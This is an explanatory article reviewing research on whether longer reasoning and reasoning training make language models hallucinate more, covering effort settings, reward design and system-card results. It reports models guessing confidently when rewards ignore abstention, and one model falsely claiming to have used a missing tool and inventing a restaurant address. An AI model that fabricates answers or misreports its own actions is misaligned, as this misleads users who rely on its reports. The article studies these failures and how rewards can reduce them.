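- Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a token budget. It ran from 256 to 2,048 tokens for the Gemini models and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude.
- Three of DeepSeek's distilled models and two Qwen3 models have neither. Whenever one of these tried to stop thinking, a program added the word "Wait" so that it would carry on, up to 12 times.

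Most of the models received a prompt to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know". GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and its grades differed from human grades in 2 of 300 cases. The study's "hallucination ratio" is the rate of wrong answers.

### Changes in right and wrong answers

o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any test. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but didn't improve further at high effort. The Gemini models improved most, gaining over 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budget had cut their thinking off partway.

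Wrong answers changed more. These are the seven models with a clear change on SimpleQA:

| Model | Change in wrong-answer rate (points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

The study gives these changes as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points. Elsewhere it describes a rise in GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% as "21.3%", which is the difference in points. GPT-5 got 14.9% of SimpleQA questions wrong at low effort. A 9-point rise would bring that to about 24%, while a 9% relative rise would bring it to only about 16%.

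The other seven models showed no consistent trend on SimpleQA. With 800 questions, chance doesn't plausibly explain the larger changes, though it could explain some of the small ones, such as Grok-3 mini's 1.7-point fall on FRAMES.

Whether GPT-5 got worse at high effort depends on the measure. Its wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 points, but its F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are right, stayed at around 52%. This implies that accuracy rose by roughly 2 points, so in every 100 questions GPT-5 answered about 11 more, getting about 2 more right and 9 more wrong.

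By contrast, *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (2025) found that extra computation improved smaller models' performance on complex open-domain questions. The two results are compatible, because complex questions leave more to work out, and accuracy and the number of wrong answers can both rise.

### New attempts and new abstentions

To find out where the changes came from, Zhao, Hooi and Ng compared each model's answers to the same question at two lengths of thinking. They kept the questions where exactly one of the two answers was wrong, and checked whether the other was correct or an abstention.

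On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers at higher effort came from questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5.0% came from questions it had answered correctly. On the other two tests, more than 85% came from declined questions.

The models that improved with longer thinking did so mostly by declining more questions, and they recalled few additional facts. When thinking longer kept Grok-3 mini from giving a wrong answer, the model declined the question 93.1% of the time and answered correctly 6.9% of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined in 88.8% of such cases.

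The percentages somewhat overstate the case, because a small model gets few SimpleQA questions right however long it thinks. It has few right answers to lose, so most of its new errors must come from abstentions. But the flat accuracy leads to the same conclusion, since right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%. If the share of right answers stays the same, any rise in wrong answers means an equal fall in abstentions.

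Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES. It gave fewer wrong answers when its thinking budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, and 71.5% of the avoided errors became right answers. At 256 tokens, it had often answered before it finished working out the question.

Extra computation doesn't always encourage guessing. Zhao, Hooi and Ng also had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common answer. Wrong answers fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, again mostly because the models abstained more often. This is probably because a model's guesses differ from one attempt to the next, so "I don't know" can be the most common answer.

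### How a guess turns into a firm answer

One SimpleQA question asks when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The reference answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and replied that it didn't know.

At high effort, the model first considered 2008 and 2004, then wrote that he was "maybe" recognized in 2005. It later suggested that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, then claimed to remember his name on AAAI's own list of fellows for that year. It wrote several times that it should answer only if sure, and each time it produced more "evidence" of the same kind. Finally, it wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005. Early on, it had also assumed that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which ruled out the right answer.

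Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly when asked, without a search tool, about the size of a bond in a 2006 Florida criminal case. With 256 tokens for thinking, it got only as far as planning a search, and it declined to answer. With 512, the summary of its thinking described several news organizations as confirming a bond of $2 million, when the bond was actually $3,000.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng call this confirmation bias, and support it by measuring where gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared in its chain of thought. The answer it eventually gave first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is earlier, as they describe it, only as a share of the chain. It is probably later in tokens, because chains at high effort were on average more than eight times as long. At high effort, most of the thinking came after the wrong answer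 had appeared, and they found that the answer kept recurring. The measurement can't show that the repetition caused the model's confidence.

### Why thinking can't add missing facts

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also give a theoretical reason for accuracy to level off, based on what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from a general pattern. OpenAI illustrates the idea with pet photos labeled with the pet's birthday. A model can learn to tell cats from dogs in the photos, but it can't work out a pet's birthday from them, however good it gets at reading photos.

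Let *A* be the right answer to a question, *M* the trained model, *T* the text it generates while thinking and *R* its final answer. With no search or documents, the right answer can affect the thinking only through what the model learned in training, so influence runs in one direction:

A → M → T → R

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the amount that knowing X tells you about Y. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, says that it cannot grow along such a chain:

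I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

The final answer therefore holds no more information about the truth than the model did before it started thinking. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and information is measured in bits,

accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) ÷ log₂ m

A question about someone's birthday has 365 possible answers. If the model learned nothing about that person's birthday, the upper limit on its chance of answering correctly is 1 ÷ 8.5, or about 12%, where 8.5 is the base-2 logarithm of 365. The limit is loose, since the true chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 365, but it stays the same however long the model thinks.

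Abstentions count as failures in this formula, which gives a second result:

wrong-answer rate ≥ share of questions answered − limit on accuracy

A model that answers half of such birthday questions must get at least 38% of all the questions wrong, and this minimum rises if the model answers more of them. Experiments have found that longer thinking makes a model answer more, but the theory does not predict this, and Zhao, Hooi and Ng leave the cause to future work.

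The argument is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that thinking helps models recall single facts. The limit depends on what a model has stored, and a quick answer may use only part of that. Thinking can recover more of it, up to the limit, for example by bringing up related facts.

It is harder to know whether a real model has reached its limit. Nobody can measure I(A; M) for GPT-5 and a given fact. If accuracy stays flat as the model thinks longer, that is consistent with missing knowledge but doesn't prove it, because the model might have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it however long it thinks. Gekhman and colleagues found that some right answers appear in only a few of 100 attempts. In those cases the model has some information about the answer, though perhaps too little to pick it out.

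GPT-5 mini answered 200 web-research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test built around facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. More effort with a search tool can also mean more searching, so the improvement may not be due to thinking alone.

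### How much depends on the prompt

Zhao, Hooi and Ng told the models to answer only if sure, but removed that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which had declined more than 80% of the questions under it. They also told Claude to use its whole thinking budget. Because GPT-5 kept the instruction, GPT-5 mini's rise of more than 15 points can't be compared directly with GPT-5's rise of 9 points.

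They also repeated the SimpleQA test on four of the models without the instruction to abstain. Wrong answers were much more common, at over 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and over 90% for Qwen3-8B. Longer thinking didn't consistently reduce them in any of the four.

These results are also limited because they start from a model that is already thinking. At its minimal setting, which produced no reasoning tokens, GPT-5 got 24.5% of SimpleQA questions wrong. That fell to 14.9% at low effort. At high effort it got about 24% wrong, nearly the same as with no reasoning, but it answered about twice as many questions correctly.

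### Effort settings in later models

Artificial Analysis, the company behind *AA-Omniscience*, publishes results for some models at more than one effort level. The next table uses its March 2026 figures for accuracy and guess rate, and the other columns are calculated from those two. All figures are percentages, and "declined" includes partly right answers.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate | Error rate among attempts |
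|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low → high | 37 → 41 | 47 → 49 | 15 → 11 | 76 → 82 | 56 → 55 |
| GPT-5.2, medium → extra high | 38 → 44 | 38 → 45 | 25 → 11 | 61 → 80 | 50 → 51 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium → high | 22 → 24 | 33 → 41 | 45 → 35 | 42 → 54 | 60 → 63 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low → high | 14 → 16 | 74 → 79 | 12 → 5 | 87 → 94 | 84 → 84 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low → high | 16 → 22 | 66 → 72 | 18 → 7 | 78 → 91 | 81 → 77 |
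| Gemini 3 Pro, low → high | 47 → 56 | 45 → 40 | 8 → 4 | 85 → 91 | 49 → 42 |

The full list has 11 models with at least two levels of thinking. More thinking raised the guess rate for all 11 and the wrong-answer rate for all but Gemini 3 Pro. The error rate among attempted questions changed by less than 4 points for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, where it fell by 7 points. So with more thinking, the models answered more questions, but their accuracy on attempted questions stayed about the same.

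This is good support for Zhao, Hooi and Ng's main finding because it comes from a different test with 6,000 questions. But accuracy rose more than in their study, by 6 points for GPT-5.2 and 9 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5's wrong answers rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. At low effort, GPT-5 declined 15% of these questions, compared with 44% of SimpleQA under the stricter prompt, so it had fewer abstentions that could become wrong answers.

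By autumn 2026, switching between the top effort settings barely changed the best models' results. On *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra's net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) was 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 66% at extra high and 67% at maximum. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has a revised question set, shows the same one-point gap for Fable 5.1. These comparisons leave out the lower settings, where effort might matter more.

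Changing the model can affect the guess rate far more than changing the effort. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had a guess rate of 92%, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a guess rate of 51% and accuracy 4 points higher. The largest change from effort alone in the March figures was 19 points, for GPT-5.2. Developers can therefore reduce the tendency to guess after long thinking.

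Other kinds of tests show a smaller effect from reasoning effort. Jung and Gonen found no increase in gpt-oss-20b's hallucinations about invented names as effort rose, although many of its longer replies were unfinished. In the gridworld that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-5.5's error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no thinking to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate was 7.2% without thinking and between 7.7% and 8.1% at every effort level from low to maximum.

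The gridworld result also shows that missing facts can't be the only reason extra thinking fails to help. Even when given the map, GPT-5.5 got about a quarter of the questions about causes and effects wrong at every setting, and Sonnet 4.6's error rate on them was 25.0% at low effort and 27.1% at maximum.

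## Models tested before and after a controlled training run

A controlled training run comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training than comparing R1 with V3 or switching thinking on and off. Researchers test a model, put it through a known course of training, and then give it the same test again. Any change beyond chance must come from the training. Researchers can also repeat the run with only the reward changed to measure the reward's effect.

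Most of these runs are much smaller and simpler than R1's training, since they use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and a single kind of training data. They show what a type of training can do to a model, but not how much it affected any commercial model.

### Mathematics training and refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. As in R1's training on mathematics, "I don't know" earned the same as a wrong answer. They then tested the models on three sets of questions with no answer:

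- 600 school word problems from a set called UMWP
- 1,032 factual questions from a set called SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located
- 246 competition problems that they had altered to make unanswerable.

Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Refusal rates still fell after training for all four models on all three sets, and 11 of the 12 rates ended below 10%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterward.

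The starting models already refused few unanswerable problems, with average refusal rates between 0% and about 20%. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 70% of the unanswerable problems before training and 92% after, a relative increase of about a third, which is smaller than the fall in refusals suggests. The scoring counted a refusal only if the answer box contained the exact words "I don't know", so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words got no credit.

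In one of the original competition problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting at 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version does not give the starting number, so the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In this table, the percentage before each arrow is for the model with ordinary training, and the percentage after it is for the model with the mixed training. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and AMC 2023 is a mathematics competition.

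| Model | UMWP refused | SelfAware refused | Altered problems refused | GSM8K right | AMC 2023 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

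The three larger models now refused most unanswerable questions, far more than they had before any training. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Losses in accuracy were mostly small, and the largest were on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. But when unanswerable problems made up 50% of the training, average accuracy on the answerable tests was about 10 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 points lower for Llama than with ordinary training.

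The SelfAware result is less convincing than it looks because all the answerable questions tested were in mathematics. Nobody checked whether the models had also begun to refuse answerable factual questions.

### Tools that do not exist

Many models can call tools, which are programs that do things like look up the weather or search a database. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when the tool they need is missing. They wrote requests for 296 different tools. In one task, the user names a tool but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They used R1 to judge whether each reply was a hallucination.

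They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, which involve no tools. Its hallucination rate rose on both tasks as its mathematics improved. This is their most relevant result for reasoning models in general, but the paper shows it only in a graph.

It does give figures for a second run, which trained the same model to reason and call tools in artificial tasks. The table shows hallucination rates in percent.

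| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| After tool training | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Tool training without the thinking step | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| After tool training, with a prompt forbidding tools it lacks | 87.5 | 98.9 |
| After tool training and preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 |

Without the thinking step, the rates rose much less, so practice at calling tools doesn't explain most of the increase.

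Some of these errors are hallucinations in the ordinary sense. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, the model falsely claimed to have used the tool and gave a false address, "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The task with an irrelevant tool is further from the usual meaning of hallucination. The judge counted any use of the irrelevant tool as a hallucination, but a model that calls a calculator at the wrong moment hasn't stated anything false. The prompt for this task also told the model to call functions to get information "if needed". In a working system, a bad call would usually return an error, and the model could then tell the user that it had no suitable tool. The 90% on the first task is therefore better evidence of fabrication than the 100% on the second.

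Preference training, in which the model learned to prefer honest replies over invented tool results, lowered both rates but also cut its score on the tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between reliability and ability. One method tested on one model is limited evidence for that conclusion, and mixing in unanswerable problems reduced the mathematics models' performance much less.

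### Changing only the reward

The usual explanation for these results is that the reward makes guessing worthwhile. Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing earns *p* on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer earns −1 and declining still earns 0, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so declining is better whenever *p* is below one half.

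Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SimpleQA, tested this in *TruthRL* by training the same models with each kind of reward. Their right-or-wrong reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Their three-way reward is the same except that declining gets 0. Like DeepSeek, they scored each attempt relative to others at the same question. If one attempt is wrong and another declines, the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-way reward gives the wrong attempt −1 and the other 0, which become relative scores (advantages) of −1 and +1, so training makes declining more likely.

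The models were trained on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering test, and then tested on CRAG and three other tests. The table shows the average results without documents, in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62 |
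| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Three-way | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Three-way | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 41 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, both models almost stopped declining to answer, so they gave more right answers and about 10 percentage points more wrong ones. The share of attempted answers that were wrong hardly changed. OpenAI reported a similar pattern for o3 on SimpleQA, but here the reward is known. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half for Llama and by almost four fifths for Qwen.

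When the models also received retrieved documents, the same right-or-wrong reward lowered Llama's wrong-answer rate from 54.1% to 47.7% but raised Qwen's from 46.5% to 50.1%. A reward that encourages guessing can still reduce wrong answers if the model learns to find enough correct answers.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for declining to answer when they tested Llama on CRAG with documents. As they raised it from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%, and right answers from 58% to 57% to 51%. A developer can therefore use this reward to choose how cautious a model is, at least within this range.

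A model that becomes too cautious can give fewer correct answers. After training with the three-way reward, Qwen without documents declined 91% of the questions in MuSiQue, which take several steps to answer. It got only 3.6% right, down from 7.9% before training.

These runs are good evidence about rewards but weaker evidence about typical reasoning training, because the models trained on factual questions rather than mathematics or programming. The benefit also seems smaller for larger models. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the three-way reward lowered the average wrong-answer rate from 28.6% to 21.0%.

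### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with a method they call RLCR. The reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, but the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, a model can't gain by giving deliberately bad answers with low confidence.

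They compared RLCR with ordinary right-or-wrong training in one pair of runs on HotpotQA (questions about supplied paragraphs) and another on mathematics. The "other" rows average results from tests on subjects outside the training. Each cell shows results for the starting model, then ordinary training, then RLCR. Calibration error is based on the model's stated confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
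|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7 / 63.0 / 62.1 | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.3 / 53.9 / 56.2 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1 / 72.9 / 72.7 | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 47.8 / 52.5 / 50.9 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 |

Damani and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show what they write, that right-or-wrong rewards often make models give more incorrect answers in other subjects. They pressed the models to answer every question, so the wrong-answer rate is roughly 100 minus accuracy. After ordinary training, that rate was about the same on the six other tests and almost 5 points lower on the five. Only the stated confidence got worse. The change was slight, and part of it could come from the procedure, because they asked the starting model and the trained model for their confidence in different ways.

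RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar subjects with little effect on accuracy. Whether this counts as less hallucination depends on how the model presents its answers. A wrong answer labeled "20% confident" is still wrong, but the model hasn't presented it as fact. Changing the reward reduced calibration error more than changing the prompt did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on the six other tests only from 0.46 to 0.39.

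One variant was first trained briefly to imitate 500 examples, then trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy on the five other tests was 43.8%, lower than the starting model's. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that imitation training can reduce factual recall.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

Li and Ng, who found that R1 was less truthful than V3, also trained models to hallucinate less. Their method, FSPO, checks the chain of thought as well as the final answer. They trained on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with passages from Wikipedia. For the factual questions, Vectara's classifier, HHEM, compared each sentence of reasoning with the passages and scored it +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. FSPO then added the average of these scores to the reward for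 a right answer.

FSPO also adjusts the credit for individual sentences. If an answer does better than the others in its group but contains a sentence that contradicts the evidence, training makes that sentence less likely and the rest of the answer more likely. Ordinary training would make the whole answer more likely, including the false sentence.

After the training run, Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 61.8% to 41.6% on TruthfulQA, from 60.5% to 48.0% on HalluQA and from 52.0% to 17.0% on HaluEval. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. Two other models, one from the Llama family, also improved on all three hallucination tests.

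Some of the HaluEval gain may come from learning to follow the answer format, since the starting error rate of 52% is slightly worse than guessing. To separate the effects, Li and Ng also trained the model on the same data with a reward only for right answers. They report that FSPO did better on both HaluEval and a mathematics test, but they show this comparison only as curves.

### Rewarding facts in long answers

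Chen and colleagues, who found higher hallucination rates in long answers by R1 and QwQ-32B, then trained a reasoning model of their own. They began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training. It first learned to imitate the most accurate of its own reasoned answers, and then had reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those that VeriScore finds support for. *B* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The three parts reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ are the weights of the last two. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

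A model can easily raise its precision without giving better answers, either by saying less or by changing the subject. In an early run, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave a nearly useless answer in which almost every claim was true. It said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The next table shows the effect of each part of the reward, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

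| Reward | Hallucination rate (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 30.3 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 25.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 31.9 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.9 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 33.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

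Combining precision and detail produced the lowest hallucination rate, but also the answers that GPT-4o rated worst, because the model padded them with true but irrelevant statements.

The main result, a 23.1-point fall in the hallucination rate, comes from the model trained on precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail (λ = 0). Its answers still became more detailed, possibly because the "+1" in the precision formula lowers the scores of very short answers. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98.

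The finished model writes a chain of thought and makes about half as many unsupported claims as the non-reasoning model it came from, so reasoning training does not have to increase hallucination. But VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final grades, though with different language models doing the checking. Since VeriScore marks many claims as unsupported only because a search is inconclusive, the model may partly have learned to choose facts that are easy to find online.

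### If the reward decides the direction

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears in four of these studies. It became less likely to refuse unanswerable problems after ordinary mathematics training, and more truthful after training with rewards for abstention, factual steps or supported claims. If larger models respond the same way, reasoning training has no single effect on hallucination. The effect would depend more on how the developer's reward scored "I don't know" and how many training questions had that as the best answer.

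Developers seldom publish either detail, so a comparison of two released models partly reflects unknown choices about rewards. By changing the rewards, a company could greatly change its next model's hallucination rate without changing how much the model reasons. It may have a reason not to reduce hallucinations this way, because the extra refusals in Shi and colleagues' runs lowered scores by up to 10 points on a mathematics competition, and companies use such tests to advertise their reasoning models.

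## Models released since August 2025

Hallucination rates rose from OpenAI's o1 to o3, but its next major reasoning model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, made fewer factual errors than o3 on all the factual tests in its system card. Since then, hallucination rates have risen in some new models and fallen in others, even within one company. On a closed-book test that covers most of the newer models, reasoning models' guess rates range from 4% to 94%.

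### GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o

OpenAI built GPT-5 as two models for ChatGPT: gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o and answers without a long chain of thought, and gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that replaced o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) compares all four on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, with web browsing turned on. A model judge, which could also search the web, identified and checked the factual claims in each answer.

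| Model | Reasoning model | Claims with an error (%) | Answers with a major error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 12.9 | 20.6 |
| gpt-5-main | No | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| o3 | Yes | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 4.5 | 4.8 |

On these prompts, o3 was about as reliable as GPT-4o, so its poor PersonQA result doesn't seem to carry over to everyday questions with browsing. In the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model had less than half the error rate of the non-reasoning model on both measures. The card doesn't describe what each was built from, so the two may differ in more than reasoning.

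People who checked the judge's verdicts agreed with them on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge had found more real errors than the people had. This leaves a lot of doubt about the exact figure of 4.5%. It matters less for the comparison with o3, unless the judge missed more errors in one model's style of writing than in the other's.

The card also covers three public sets of questions that call for long answers, two from LongFact and one from FActScore. On these, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, both with and without browsing, so better use of search can't be the whole reason for the improvement.

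On SimpleQA, without browsing, the gap was much smaller. The last three columns are calculated from the card's figures, and all numbers are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among attempts | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 44 | 52 | 4 | 54 | 93 |
| gpt-5-main | No | 46 | 47 | 7 | 51 | 87 |
| o3 | Yes | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 100 |
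| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 89 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Yes | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 |

gpt-5-thinking got 9 points more right than gpt-5-main and 7 points fewer wrong. Its accuracy was almost the same as o3's, and most of its 6-point drop in wrong answers came from declining. (o3 and GPT-4o both did 5 or 6 points better here than in OpenAI's earlier figures, so it is safest to compare models only within this table.)

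The largest change was between the two small reasoning models. For every hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 51 more than o4-mini did, and gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. OpenAI used this pair in its September 2025 post on hallucination to show the problem with ranking models by accuracy, which would put o4-mini slightly ahead.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two days before GPT-5. Their results in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) look much more like o4-mini's than gpt-5-thinking-mini's.

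| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 17 | 78 | 5 | 82 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 91 | 2 | 93 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 23 | 75 | 2 | 76 |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 49 | 21 | 62 |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 53 | 31 | 77 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 36 | 28 | 50 |

OpenAI attributes the results to the models' small size, as it had for o4-mini. Size explains why the gpt-oss models got so few questions right, but not why they answered nearly all of SimpleQA. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, another small reasoning model released the same week, got only slightly more questions right than gpt-oss-120b but declined to answer half of them.

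gpt-oss-20b was wrong about as often as the non-reasoning GPT-4o mini on both tests (91% and 53%, against 91% and 52%). gpt-oss-120b did somewhat better, mainly on SimpleQA. OpenAI never released a version of either gpt-oss model without reasoning training, so no closer comparison is possible.

### Why tests reward guessing

In September 2025 the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and three co-authors published a paper with the same title as the company's post. They argue, in part, that if only right answers earn points, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues tested the same argument with rewards, while Kalai and colleagues apply it to the benchmarks that developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to keep one that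 guesses.

They propose putting a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. The model knows the rule in advance, so nobody has to guess how cautious a test wants it to be.

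Kalai and colleagues intend the argument to cover language models in general, including those that reason or search, but it is no reason to expect reasoning models to guess more than others. It also doesn't explain why o3 declined to answer so much less often than o1, even though OpenAI judged both by much the same benchmarks.

Two of the paper's examples suggest which mistakes reasoning can fix. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the answer in ten attempts, while R1 spelled the word out and reliably found the single D. V3 was also asked for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Spelling out the steps wouldn't help with the birthday question. V3 doesn't write a long chain of thought, so such guessing is not unique to reasoning models.

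### OpenAI's later system cards

OpenAI has kept reporting on hallucination but has changed the test more than once. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), published for GPT-5.2, compared three generations of OpenAI's reasoning models using prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Answers with a major error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 | 7.3 |
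| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8 | 5.8 |

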